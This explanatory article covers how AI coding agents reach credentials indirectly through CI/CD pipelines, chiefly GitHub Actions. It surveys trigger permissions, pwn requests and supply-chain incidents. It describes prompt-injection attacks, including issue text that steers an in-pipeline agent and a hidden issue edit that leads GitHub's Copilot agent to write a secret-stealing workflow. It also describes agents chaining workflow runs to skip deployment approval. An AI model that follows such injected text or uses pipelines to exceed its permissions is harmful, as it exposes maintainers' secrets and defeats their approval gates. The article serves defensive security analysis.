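# Second-order execution: AI agents, CI pipelines and the permissions they reach indirectly

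## What second-order execution is

Second-order execution happens when an AI agent changes something and a different system then runs code because of that change, under that system's own permissions. The agent might edit a test file, save a value or write a comment. Minutes or days later, an automated process acts on the change, often using credentials that nobody gave the agent. This usually happens in software development, where agents write a lot of code and automation has long built, tested and released whatever code people submit.

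This happens constantly and is mostly harmless. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, gathered code changes that five commercial agents had proposed on GitHub and counted 99,930 completed automated runs across 31,048 proposals, a little over three runs each. About 93% of the proposals in the data didn't change the automation's own configuration, but the runs started anyway because the automation is meant to run on proposed changes. The security problem is that those runs may be able to do things the agent could not.

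### The parts

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running commands or calling services. A *pipeline* is automation that builds, tests or releases software in response to events in a code repository, often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). Most of the public evidence concerns one product, GitHub Actions, so its terms are defined here. GitHub describes a *workflow* as a file in the repository that lists the steps to run and the events that start them, written in YAML, a plain-text configuration format. A *trigger* is an event that starts the workflow, such as a pushed commit, a new pull request (a proposal to merge a change), a new issue or a scheduled time. The steps run on a *runner*, which on GitHub's hosted service is a newly created virtual machine.

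Runs need credentials for most useful work. A *secret* is a stored credential, such as a key for publishing a package. According to GitHub's *Secrets* page, a run can read a secret only if the workflow file includes it, and owners can withhold some secrets until a reviewer approves the job. This approval step is called an *approval gate*. GitHub creates the *job token* (GITHUB_TOKEN) at the start of each job rather than storing it. The token is limited to the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job ends. A *privileged run* has secrets or a job token that can write, while outside contributions normally get a restricted run.

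*Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if its operator had written it, such as a hidden line in a CV telling a screening model to approve the candidate. In December 2025, David C explained why the problem is so hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

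### First-order and second-order

In first-order execution, the agent runs the code itself. Each command runs in the agent's own environment, and the agent's permissions limit what the command can do. The familiar controls all apply: the sandbox, the user approval prompt before each command, and the log of tool calls.

In second-order execution, the agent's last recorded action may be something routine, such as saving a file. The code runs later, on another machine and with different credentials, and its activity is recorded in a log that the agent's operator may never open. A sandbox around the agent doesn't restrict the code, because it runs outside the sandbox.

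The term is relative to a particular agent. Suppose agent A files an issue and a pipeline starts agent B to sort it. If B then runs a command on the runner, that is first-order execution for B and second-order execution for A. Much of the attack research puts a human stranger in A's position, someone who can open an issue and do nothing else. The path from the issue to the command is the same either way, so this research does bear on agents with equally few permissions. (It is no evidence about how often an agent would go down that path unprompted.)

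### Effective authority

An agent's list of permissions therefore understates what the agent can bring about. Write P(a) for the permissions of agent a, and P(r) for the permissions of an automated run r. The agent's *effective authority* is then

E(a) = P(a) ∪ P(r₁) ∪ P(r₂) ∪ …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are all the runs whose behaviour a can influence, whether directly or by way of another run. The notation is home-made, but the distinction under it is an old one. In 2003 Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, separated permission, meaning what a program may do to things it can access directly, from authority, which also takes in the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without ever having had the permission.

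The agent must have influenced the run, but it doesn't matter who started it. For example, an agent might edit a build script on Monday, a colleague might merge the edit on Tuesday, and a scheduled job might run the script on Wednesday. The job belongs in E(a) even though the agent didn't trigger it.

An agent can also change what a workflow does without editing the workflow file, because workflows often call scripts and load settings from elsewhere in the repository. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, identified by hand the files that decided the outcome of one automated task in each of 20 public repositories (a median of 5 files, at most 44), then checked 5,251 past commits. Of the 542 commits that changed at least one of those files, 296 (54.6%) left the main file, usually the workflow, unchanged. All of these commits were ordinary development, with no attacker involved.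 Hossen chose the repositories because their tasks relied on other files, so the percentage shouldn't be read as a rate for software in general. But it does show that an agent barred from editing the workflow file can still have plenty of influence over the run.

E(a) is an upper bound on what the agent can reach, and sometimes a very loose one, because it counts any influence over a run as access to everything the run holds. If an agent picks which of five labels a run attaches to an issue, E(a) includes even a publishing key that no choice of label could cause the run to use. Miller and Shapiro describe the same looseness in any bound computed from the arrangement of permissions alone. Computing such a bound implicitly assumes that every program is hostile, so the result can reliably rule access out but can't confirm it. The agent can't reach anything outside E(a), but to learn whether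 it can reach something inside, someone has to check what the run does with the agent's contribution.

The reliable "no" also depends on finding every run and every file that matters, which is difficult. Hossen drafted 30 lists of the files a task reads, then checked them reference by reference. Only 8 needed no changes.

### A toy example

Suppose a small company lets its agent push to feature branches (working copies of the code, separate from the main version) and open pull requests in its repository, but not merge them. When a pull request opens from one of the company's own branches, the pipeline builds the code, runs the tests, publishes a preview package and deploys a preview site. For convenience, the pipeline does all of this in a single job, which therefore holds three credentials: a job token that can write to the repository, a key for the package registry, and a key for the company's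 cloud account.

| Action | Direct authority, P(a) | Effective authority, E(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Push to feature branches | Yes | Yes |
| Open pull requests | Yes | Yes |
| Write elsewhere in the repository (job token) | No | Up to what the token allows |
| Publish packages (registry key) | No | Up to what the key allows |
| Change cloud resources (cloud key) | No | Up to what the key allows |

The agent edits a helper file that the tests load, then opens a pull request. The runner fetches the branch and starts the tests, which load the helper and execute its code in a job that holds all three credentials. The agent never gets a new permission, and its own log shows a push and a pull request, both of which it was allowed to make.

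Suppose the company then removes the test job's credentials and moves publishing to a separate run that starts only after a person has merged the change. The pull request's own run now adds almost nothing to E(a), but the publishing run stays in E(a) because it builds code the agent wrote. A reviewer now has to merge the agent's edit before it can run with the registry key, so the company's safety depends on what that reviewer notices. The formula doesn't account for this review, which is another reason to treat it as an upper bound.

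### The confused deputy and ambient authority

Security people have known a version of this problem since the 1970s. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The staff wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in the system directory where it was installed, so they gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, then let it overwrite the billing records.

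Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence from the staff, and could not state which one it was using for which file. In this literature, a deputy is a program that handles authority from more than one source, and a confused deputy is one that somebody has manipulated into misusing that authority. Hardy considers the obvious patches, and none of them works. Rejecting file names in other directories would break a useful feature. Rejecting the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and the list of blocked names would need an update with every new one.

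A pipeline run is built the same way. Its credentials come from the maintainers, and its code comes in part from whoever proposed the change. Hardy remarked that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. A test job can likewise be harmless for years, then become a path to the cloud account when a colleague adds one key to it, even if the tests haven't changed. The pipeline is worse in one respect, because a contributor to a repository supplies a program, whereas the Tymshare user could choose only a file name.

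Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an object that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have had none to give. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines the opposite arrangement, *ambient authority*, as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a door that has no key and opens if the person walking up to it is worthy.

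Writers on AI agents use the term more loosely, for any credential available in the environment where a program runs. The strict definition excludes these credentials, because code that reads a key from the environment and presents it has selected that key. The loose sense is still the useful one for pipelines, because the danger is that any code in the job can use the credential, whatever the maintainers meant it for.

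### Pipelines as privilege amplifiers

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the idea for agents. Goel, who works at Microsoft, models an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P): a language model M, a set of tools T, an execution environment E (not the effective authority E(a) above) and the privileges P available to the agent. Security risks arise when P exceeds what the task needs and the excess privileges propagate through the tools, particularly when untrusted text influences which tool calls the agent makes.

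In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent runs in a sandboxed container but can start workflows and read their logs. The workflows run elsewhere with production credentials, network access and permission to deploy, so Goel calls pipelines "privilege amplification" mechanisms. The agent can write a script, start the run that executes it, and then read the log, which may contain a token. It can also chain triggers so that they skip the approval a deployment would normally need.

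Other work on agent permissions assumes that authority shrinks rather than grows as it is delegated. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a well-formed chain of delegation as one in which each step, from the person to the agent to the tool, has less authority than the one before. It recommends making the decisive check when the agent calls a tool. In the toy example, that check would correctly allow an ordinary push, and the authority would grow afterwards on a machine the check didn't cover. Checking tool calls is still worthwhile, but whoever writes the policy has to know what a push sets off.

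Goel's threat model is deliberately mild. The agent is "benign but fallible": it tries to do its job but may misread the request, make a mistake or be influenced by something it reads. Attackers cannot alter the agent's code or the infrastructure and can only put text and files where the agent will find them. Everything else works as designed, so the threat does not depend on a software bug. Apart from one small experiment, Goel argues from how the systems are designed and does not measure how often these failures happen in practice.

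The mild assumption covers most of the disclosed cases, but effective authority doesn't depend on it. E(a) is the same whether the agent is careless, tricked or hostile, although these agents would differ in how much of it they used.

### How influence reaches a run

An agent can influence a privileged run by four main routes.

- Code the pipeline runs. The agent changes source code, a test, a build script or a setting, and the run executes or obeys it, as in the toy example.
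- Output that later steps use. An agent working inside a pipeline produces an answer, such as a list of labels, and an ordinary script further along acts on it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, call the attack on this route "Prompt-to-Script".
- Files shared between runs. Pipelines keep downloaded components and build results to save time, so one run can leave behind a file that a more privileged run later loads.
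- Text read by an agent that the pipeline starts. The run launches an agent to review a pull request or sort an issue, and the text of that request or issue steers what the agent does with the run's credentials. Older attacks on pipelines had to smuggle in something a script would parse as code. On this route, as Wang and colleagues point out, persuasive English is enough.

The last route is the newest, and it is no longer rare. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched the workflow histories of about 197,000 active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found that 6,345 of them, or 3.2%, had set up a coding agent in their pipelines at some point. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%. Nearly three quarters of the inferred tasks were review and triage, which consist largely of reading what other people have written. The count covers only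 repositories with at least 300 commits, and it records what workflow files declare, not what ran. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a plain code search in September 2026 that returned roughly 30,300 workflow files mentioning one such tool, Anthropic's Claude Code Action.

This route also has two deputies. The first is the run, which carries the maintainers' credentials while handling a stranger's text. The second is the language model that reads the text. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that engineers can only make its confusion less likely and limit the damage, whereas they could repair Hardy's compiler.

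Attackers can also combine routes. Wang and colleagues describe a case called Clinejection, in which the text of an issue steered an agent inside a pipeline. Poisoned files in a shared cache then carried the effect to a release workflow that had never read the issue, and that workflow was used to publish an unauthorised package.

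## How a pipeline decides what to run and with which permissions

An agent's effective authority in a repository depends on who can start each run, whose instructions the run follows and which credentials it holds. On GitHub Actions, the trigger determines most of this. Changing only the trigger can turn a harmless workflow into one that lets a stranger steal the project's publishing key.

### From an event to a run

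When something happens in a repository, such as a push or a new issue, GitHub looks for workflow files that name that event. Owners can add filters so that a workflow starts only for certain branches or changes to certain files.

GitHub then chooses which version of the workflow file to use, since each branch and pull request can have its own. For some events it uses the version on the *default branch*, the project's main line, which outsiders can't change. For others it uses the version in the proposed change, so whoever wrote the change also controls what the workflow does.

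The run then gets a job token and, if the trigger permits it, secrets. The workflow file can state what the token may do. If it doesn't, the repository's default applies. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, recounts that every job token could originally read and write almost everything in its repository. GitHub made the default read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories, and owners of older ones had to change the setting themselves. The same workflow file can therefore give its runs different permissions in an old repository than in a new one.

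Finally, the runner carries out the steps. One of the first is usually the *checkout*, which copies the repository's code onto the runner. By default, the checkout fetches the version that matches the workflow file. The workflow's author can configure it to fetch a different version, and then trusted instructions operate on code that nobody has reviewed. Several of the attacks described below exploited this.

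Whoever controls a release build controls what users install, even if the run holds no secret and can't write to the repository. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore also counts a workflow as privileged if it produces something sensitive, such as a release build.

### What each trigger allows

The rules below come mostly from GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. "Secrets" means the secrets named in the workflow file, and "job token" means a token with the permissions set by that file or by the repository's default.

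| Trigger | Who can cause it | Whose workflow file | Authority of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `push` | Anyone with write access | The pushed commit's | Job token and secrets |
| `pull_request` | Anyone who can open a pull request | The proposed change's, merged with the target branch | From the repository's own branches: job token and secrets. From a fork: read-only token, no secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone who can open a pull request | The default branch's | Job token and secrets, even for a fork |
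| `issues` | Anyone who can open an issue | The default branch's | Job token and secrets |
| `workflow_run` | Whoever caused the earlier run that it follows | The default branch's | Job token and secrets, even if the earlier run had neither secrets nor write access |
| `workflow_dispatch` | Anyone with write access, or a program holding a suitable token | The chosen branch's or tag's, provided the file also exists on the default branch | Job token and secrets |
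| `schedule` | Nobody: the clock starts it | The default branch's | Job token and secrets |

By default, if outsiders can trigger a privileged run, GitHub takes the instructions from the default branch, and the outsider supplies only data, such as a title, a comment or the existence of a pull request. If the instructions come from the outsider's own file, GitHub withholds the credentials. A workflow becomes vulnerable when its author overrides either of these defaults, or when the outsider's data can be executed as code.

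The permissions in the `push` row also apply to workflows GitHub runs on unmerged branches, so a contributor with write access can add a new workflow on a side branch and have it run with the repository's secrets before anyone has reviewed it. Protecting the default branch doesn't prevent this. The owner has to restrict the secrets themselves, for instance by requiring approval before a workflow can use them. `workflow_dispatch` allows much the same thing, since the person starting the run picks the branch that supplies the workflow file.

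`workflow_run` is designed to let a privileged workflow follow an unprivileged one. A project might test a stranger's code in a restricted run, then start a second workflow that has permission to post the results as a comment. The second workflow starts whether or not the first succeeded, unless its author adds a check, and it can download files that the first one produced. Those files may have come from the stranger's code, so safety depends on the second workflow reading them without executing them. GitHub limits such chains to three levels.

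A workflow triggered by `schedule` runs the latest commit on the default branch, so anyone who can change that branch can change what runs. It can run as often as every five minutes. GitHub associates the run with a user account, often that of someone who changed the schedule, but removing that person from the organisation doesn't stop the runs. An owner who reviews permissions by going through a list of current staff could easily overlook these runs.

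### Forks and Dependabot

A *fork* is a copy of a repository under another account. Strangers use forks to propose changes to projects they don't have permission to edit. A pull request from a fork needs testing like any other, but a stranger may have written its workflow file and all the code the workflow calls. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is why `pull_request` gives a fork's run a read-only token and none of the repository's other secrets.

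GitHub may also hold the run until a maintainer approves it, particularly for a first-time contributor. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the change first and to be especially alert to edits in the folder that contains the workflow files. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because most of the relevant commits in Hossen's sample left the main file unchanged. The approval has a modest purpose, which GitHub describes as guarding against people who use free runners for their own computing. An approved run from a fork still receives no secrets.

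The gate is missing where it would matter more. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, a `pull_request_target` run starts without manual approval, although it may have secrets and a token that can write. (Since July 2026 GitHub has held runs in public repositories that it identifies as potentially malicious, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026).)

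GitHub places similar restrictions on Dependabot, its service for updating a project's outside components, for a different reason. Dependabot opens a pull request when a new version of a component appears. Its branches are inside the repository, so its runs would ordinarily get full permissions and all the repository's secrets. *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows* says that GitHub instead treats these runs as if they came from a fork, with a read-only token and access only to a separate store of Dependabot secrets. The caution makes sense because an update proposed by a trusted service can still bring in code that the project's maintainers have never seen.

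A failed Dependabot run also keeps its original, restricted privileges when a maintainer with full rights restarts it. Otherwise, a maintainer could give the new component the project's credentials just by clicking a button. Owners can still loosen the limits deliberately, by copying a key into the Dependabot store or by giving the token more permissions in the workflow file. GitHub's troubleshooting advice also includes a two-step setup that uses `pull_request_target`, which moves the risk to that trigger.

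### `pull_request_target` and the change of December 2025

The fork restrictions also stopped workflows from labeling or commenting on a stranger's pull request, because that requires a token with write access. Houwing writes that GitHub added `pull_request_target` in 2020 to solve this. It responds to the same activity as `pull_request`, but it takes both the workflow file and the default checkout from the project's own code. None of the fork's code runs unless the workflow's author arranges it, so it is reasonable for the run to have credentials.

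Until late 2025, an outsider could make GitHub run an outdated version of a project's own workflow. GitHub took the workflow from the branch that the pull request proposed to change, and the person opening the pull request chooses that branch. Old projects tend to have old branches, such as one for each past release, that still contain old workflow files. Even after a maintainer fixed a flaw on the default branch, an outsider could target an old branch and get the flawed version to run with the project's current secrets. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) acknowledged that attackers had exploited outdated workflows that maintainers presumed were fixed.

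Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has used the default branch's workflow for this trigger, whichever branch the pull request targets, so fixing the workflow there fixes it for the whole repository. The same change fixed a weakness in *environments*, which are groups of secrets that an owner can reserve for particular branches. GitHub used to check the owner's rule against the pull request's source branch, which the contributor controls, but now checks it against the version that the run is executing.

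The change put stale workflows out of reach, but a workflow on the default branch that fetches and runs a stranger's code is exactly as dangerous as before. GitHub introduced several protections against such workflows during 2026. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) describes one of them, a default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories, scheduled for 2 December 2026, that owners can override.

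### When a run causes an event

A workflow run can itself push a commit, open a pull request or label an issue, and each of these events is a possible trigger. If the rules above applied literally, a workflow that responds to every push by pushing a commit would trigger itself forever.

GitHub prevents this by not starting new runs for most events that a run creates with its job token. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists the exceptions. `workflow_dispatch` always starts a run, as does `repository_dispatch`, a similar event meant for systems outside GitHub. If a run uses its job token to open, update or reopen a pull request, GitHub creates the runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them.

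The pull request exception dates from June 2026. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) explains that pull requests from the account behind the job token previously couldn't start runs, so maintainers could accidentally merge them untested. GitHub now treats them like pull requests from Copilot, its own coding agent.

The rule doesn't cover *personal access tokens*, which act as a particular user, or *app tokens*, which act as a GitHub App, an integration that an owner has installed. Because neither belongs to the run, GitHub treats an event made with one like any other event from that user or app, and starts runs without the approval step. GitHub's documentation recommends these tokens to owners who want one workflow to start another. For example, if a workflow uses the job token to label each new issue, the label starts no other workflows. If the owner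 substitutes a personal access token, the label starts every workflow that reacts to labels, and those runs become part of the effective authority of anyone who can steer the first one.

GitHub presents the rule as protection against accidental loops, and it is a poor security boundary. When a run uses its job token to push an altered script, the push doesn't start another run, but the script stays in the repository. If it is on the default branch, the next scheduled run may execute it with access to that run's secrets. The dispatch exception allows a more direct route, because a run whose token may start workflows can deliberately start a more privileged one. Goel's scenario of an agent that gains authority by launching workflows relies on this kind of permission.

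### GitLab's rules

GitLab, a rival platform, handles some of this differently. According to its documentation, a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) from a fork normally runs its pipeline in the fork's own project, with the fork's settings and credentials, so the parent project is not at risk. A member of the parent project can choose to run the pipeline there instead, after seeing a warning. GitLab then runs the fork's pipeline file with that member's permissions and the parent project's resources and variables, which often include secrets. On GitHub, by contrast, a careless workflow can give any stranger's code this kind of access automatically. GitLab's job token also differs from GitHub's in that it takes its permissions from the user who caused the job, so the same pipeline can do more when someone with more access starts it. GitLab project owners can mark variables as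 protected, which restricts them to runs on protected branches and tags.

### Poisoned pipeline execution and the "pwn request"

*Poisoned pipeline execution* means getting a pipeline to run an attacker's code by changing something the pipeline trusts. The *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, uses the term for attacks by someone who can access the source code but not the machines that build it. It distinguishes these attacks by what the attacker changes and who the attacker is.

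In the *direct* form, the attacker edits the pipeline's configuration, which on GitHub is the workflow file. The attacker can push the edit to an unprotected branch, or submit it in a pull request if the platform runs the proposed version.

In the *indirect* form, the attacker can't change that file, or the platform ignores the changed copy, so the attacker edits something the file calls, such as a build script, a test or the settings of a code checker. The agent in the earlier toy example used this form when it edited a helper file that the tests load.

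The *public* form is a direct or indirect attack by an anonymous stranger on a public repository that accepts outside contributions. It needs no stolen account or insider. GitHub's fork restrictions remove most of the direct form's value to an attacker, because a stranger's workflow file may well run, but only in a restricted run. The indirect form remains possible wherever a privileged workflow runs a stranger's code.

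GitHub calls that last situation a *pwn request*, after the hacker slang for taking control of something. A `pull_request_target` workflow checks out unreviewed code from a fork, which typically lets that code execute with the workflow's full privileges (GitHub, 2026). The checkout only copies the code, which does no harm until a later step runs it by building or testing the project. Installing the project's components can also run code they contain, and so can loading some configuration files.

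Developers who write such workflows usually know that secrets are valuable, but they want to do something reasonable that a restricted run can't, such as testing a contribution that needs components from a private registry. `pull_request_target` gives the run the registry credential, the developer sets the checkout to fetch the contribution, and the tests pass. GitHub acknowledges in its guidance that some workflows need to fetch a fork's code with elevated trust, and says developers must make sure that later steps only inspect the code as data.

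Avoiding that one trigger isn't enough. GitHub warns that a workflow that responds to comments or follows another run is vulnerable in the same way if it fetches and executes a stranger's code. A related flaw, which involves no file, can arise because many workflows copy a pull request's title or branch name into a command. Without proper safeguards, the runner interprets part of that text as a further command. GitHub's Security Lab described both problems in 2021, Houwing notes, more than three years before the first of the attacks below.

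*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., 2022) measured how common the conditions for such attacks were in 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. It found that 99.8% of the workflows had read and write access to the repository, though read access alone would have been safer, and that 23.7% could start from a pull request and used code from the repository. The study predates the read-only default of 2023, so the 99.8% mostly reflects how few workflow authors had changed a permissive default. The 23.7% doesn't measure how many repositories a stranger could steal secrets from, because a stranger who gets code into a pull request's run gains little if that run is restricted.

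A more recent count, *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026), used zizmor, a program that looks for risky patterns in workflow files, to check the repositories of packages in PyPI, Python's public package index. In May 2026 zizmor flagged excessive permissions in 102,235 repositories, text inserted unsafely into commands or other templates in 21,166, and dangerous triggers in 7,025. These figures are upper bounds on what an attacker could exploit, because zizmor reads only the workflow file and misses protections set elsewhere, such as a read-only default token or a required reviewer for access to a secret. The paper also classified the 49 published security advisories for GitHub Actions and found that 27 concerned unsafe insertion of text and 8 concerned dangerous triggers.

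### Attacks that needed no agent

None of the attacks in this part required an AI agent. They are relevant to agents because several of the attackers started with only the right to open a pull request, which is about what a cautious owner would give an agent. Those attackers got the rest of their access from the permissions of a pipeline run.

In December 2024, attackers targeted Ultralytics, which makes a popular computer vision library. Houwing recounts that they opened a pull request from a branch with a malicious name, which a workflow inserted into a command. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) cites an analysis that traces the entry point to a `pull_request_target` workflow. The attackers needed only an account that could open a pull request.

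The run let the attackers execute code and leave poisoned files in a cache that the release workflow also used. That workflow then built and published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers uploaded two more with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. Fixing the workflow's vulnerability would not have stopped the second pair, because by then the attackers could publish without the pipeline.

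GitHub workflows can call *actions*, reusable steps that other people publish. In March 2025, more than 23,000 repositories used the action tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a commit has altered. Most referred to it by a version tag, a label such as "v45" that the action's owner can move to different code at any time.

The attackers reached tj-actions through a chain of other projects. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the chain back to a pwn request against a project connected with SpotBugs, a tool for finding bugs in Java code. The pwn request exposed a maintainer's personal access token, which the attackers used to get their own workflow into the main SpotBugs repository. That workflow gave them another maintainer's token, which had write access to reviewdog, a set of code review tools. They then altered reviewdog's setup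 action, which a tj-actions workflow used. According to Houwing, this compromise most likely exposed the tj-actions bot's personal access token.

The attackers used the bot's token to move the version tags of changed-files to malicious code. Every workflow that used the tags fetched the new code at its next run and executed it with the workflow's credentials. The code copied secrets from the runner's memory into the run's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. At the start, the attackers only had to be able to open one pull request, and each compromised run then gave them the credential to reach the next project. GitHub temporarily took the action offline, and the action's maintainers removed the malicious code and revoked the bot's token. Projects that referred to the action by the full hash of a known commit, which nobody can move to different code, were unaffected unless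 they updated during the attack.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 was a worm that spread in November 2025 through npm, the main package index for JavaScript. An infected package stole credentials from the machine that installed it, then used any npm keys it found to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. The attackers compromised the first packages through flawed workflows.

PostHog, an analytics company, described its part in the attack in a post-mortem. A stranger opened a pull request that changed a script, and a workflow that PostHog ran on outside contributions executed the altered script, all within about a minute. The run had access to a bot's personal access token, which gave write access across much of the organisation. Less than a week later, the attackers used the token to push a modified workflow, and that workflow's run gave them the company's npm publishing key. The attack therefore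 began as indirect poisoning by a stranger and continued as direct poisoning under a trusted identity. The attackers gained further permissions twice before the packages were published, each time through a workflow run. PostHog afterwards required its security team to review workflow changes and replaced its stored npm key with *trusted publishing*, in which the package index checks which workflow a publishing request comes from and issues a short-lived credential.

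**Trivy, February to March 2026.** Trivy is a security scanner from Aqua Security that many projects run in their pipelines to look for known vulnerabilities. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes a pwn request in February against a `pull_request_target` workflow that ran with a high-privilege service account's token. The attackers stole the token. Aqua did not fully replace its credentials, and the attackers could still get in three weeks later.

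According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references*, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March and moved 76 of the 77 version tags of its main action and all 7 tags of a companion action. The malicious code ran first and then let the real scan proceed, so every affected workflow appeared to work. Downstream projects trusted these tags in runs that often had access to cloud keys and publishing tokens.

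The compromise also reached PyPI, where a stranger who could open a pull request on a scanner ended up with other people's publishing rights, two organisations away. Fiedler and Larson report that the compromised scanner exposed an API token, and that attackers then published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and Telnyx, a communications package. The maintainers replaced their tokens, removed the releases and adopted trusted publishing. Trent adds that researchers estimate hundreds of thousands of credentials were exposed, and that police arrested two of the operators in August.

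The Register reported on 29 October 2026 that Radware, a security company, had identified at least 83 posts to 61 repositories in an attack campaign that September, with evidence of execution in two cases. Posting in a public repository normally takes only an account, so the attackers could make many attempts with little effort. The success rate was low, but two is a minimum, since code can run without leaving a public trace. The damage from execution depends on the run's permissions. A restricted run gives the attacker some computing time, while a privileged one can expose every secret the workflow names.

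In October 2026, the security company Socket reported credential-stealing workflows in tens of thousands of repositories. Adding a workflow to somebody else's repository requires write access, which attackers typically get through a stolen account or token. Write access alone doesn't reveal stored secrets, because GitHub lets people with sufficient rights set or replace a secret but never displays its value again. A workflow run does receive the value in usable form, so an attacker who can edit files can plant a workflow to steal cloud keys and publishing keys. Under the `push` rule, the workflow can run from a side branch that nobody merges. Deleting the file afterwards doesn't undo the theft, so the owner has to replace every secret that the workflow could have read.

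## When an agent's code change starts a pipeline

An agent's simplest route to a pipeline's credentials is to write something that the pipeline runs, including the workflow file itself.

The timing depends on where the agent's branch is. If the agent works in a fork, GitHub's restrictions normally prevent its code from running with anything valuable until the code is merged. If the agent works on a branch inside the repository, as GitHub's own coding agent does, its code can run with the project's secrets before anyone merges it, so requiring a person to review every merge comes too late to protect those secrets.

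### How often agents edit pipeline files

Agents usually don't change the pipeline's own configuration. Ghaleb found that 2,383 of 33,580 agent-written pull requests (7.1%) changed it, and nearly all the edits were to GitHub Actions workflows. Maintainers merged 67.8% of these pull requests, compared with 71.8% of the others.

Ghaleb suggests that maintainers may scrutinise pipeline changes slightly more, but the gap in merge rates could instead reflect which agents made the changes. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests in the underlying dataset, about 65%. Maintainers merged Codex's pull requests much more often than any other agent's. Yet Ghaleb's merge rates for the five agents imply that Codex wrote at most half of the pull requests that changed pipeline files, so a disproportionate share of those came from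 agents whose work is merged less often overall.

Maintainers accept most of the agents' pull requests that change pipeline files, with no consistent sign that they are stricter about these than about each agent's other pull requests. They merged 58.7% of Copilot's pull requests that changed pipeline files but only 40.9% of its others. For Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, the figures were 63.4% and 52.5%. Maintainers merged Codex's pipeline changes less often than its other pull requests, at 77.0% and 82.9%. Cursor and Claude Code showed no significant difference.

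The automated runs also passed about equally often whether or not the agent had changed a workflow (75.6% and 74.9%). This is reassuring about the agents' competence but is weak evidence of security, because a workflow that exposes a key can still pass.

The dataset covers public repositories with at least 100 stars and ends in October 2025, so it may not describe private companies or newer agents. Little other data exists. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found that repositories had a median of 22 commits affecting their workflow files, but reported no known earlier statistical research on how coding agents affect these files.

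### The Copilot disclosure

GitHub released the Copilot coding agent, now called the Copilot cloud agent, as a public preview on 19 May 2025. A maintainer assigns it an issue, and it writes the code, pushes to a branch in the repository and opens a pull request. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, security researcher Adnan Khan describes how a stranger could have used the agent to steal a repository's secrets. He reported the flaw to GitHub two days after the release.

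According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the cloud agent can push to only one branch and can't read the repository's workflow secrets, except any the owner has set aside for it. But it could write workflow files, which a job token can't do even with write access to the rest of the repository. A workflow on the agent's branch was privileged, so it could use the repository's secrets and receive a job token with write access. The agent could therefore write instructions that ran with credentials it didn't have.

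GitHub anticipated this and held every run that Copilot triggered until someone with write access approved it. Khan noticed that GitHub didn't hold runs that other people triggered, even if Copilot had written the workflow. At the time, `pull_request_target` still took its workflow from the targeted branch, so a stranger could run Copilot's workflow without approval by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch.

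The attacker still had to get Copilot to write a harmful workflow. Outsiders can't assign work to Copilot, but anyone can open an issue in a public repository, and a maintainer may assign it to Copilot. In Khan's attack, the issue described a plausible feature when the maintainer read it. The attacker added instructions in the few seconds before Copilot read the issue, then restored the original text and deleted the record of the edit. This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) flaw, in which something changes after someone checks it but before a system uses it.

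Khan thinks most maintainers would have missed well-hidden instructions anyway. But the race made it impossible for even a careful maintainer to see them before assigning the issue, and he argues that this difference matters when judging a vulnerability's severity.

The attacker's code would have run with all the secrets available to the repository's workflows and a job token with full write access. The attack required only an ordinary GitHub account and a maintainer who assigned a reasonable-looking issue. Nobody would have seen an approval request for the harmful run. Khan contrasts this with Dependabot, whose runs GitHub restricts; for Copilot, GitHub left the run's credentials in place and relied on approval alone.

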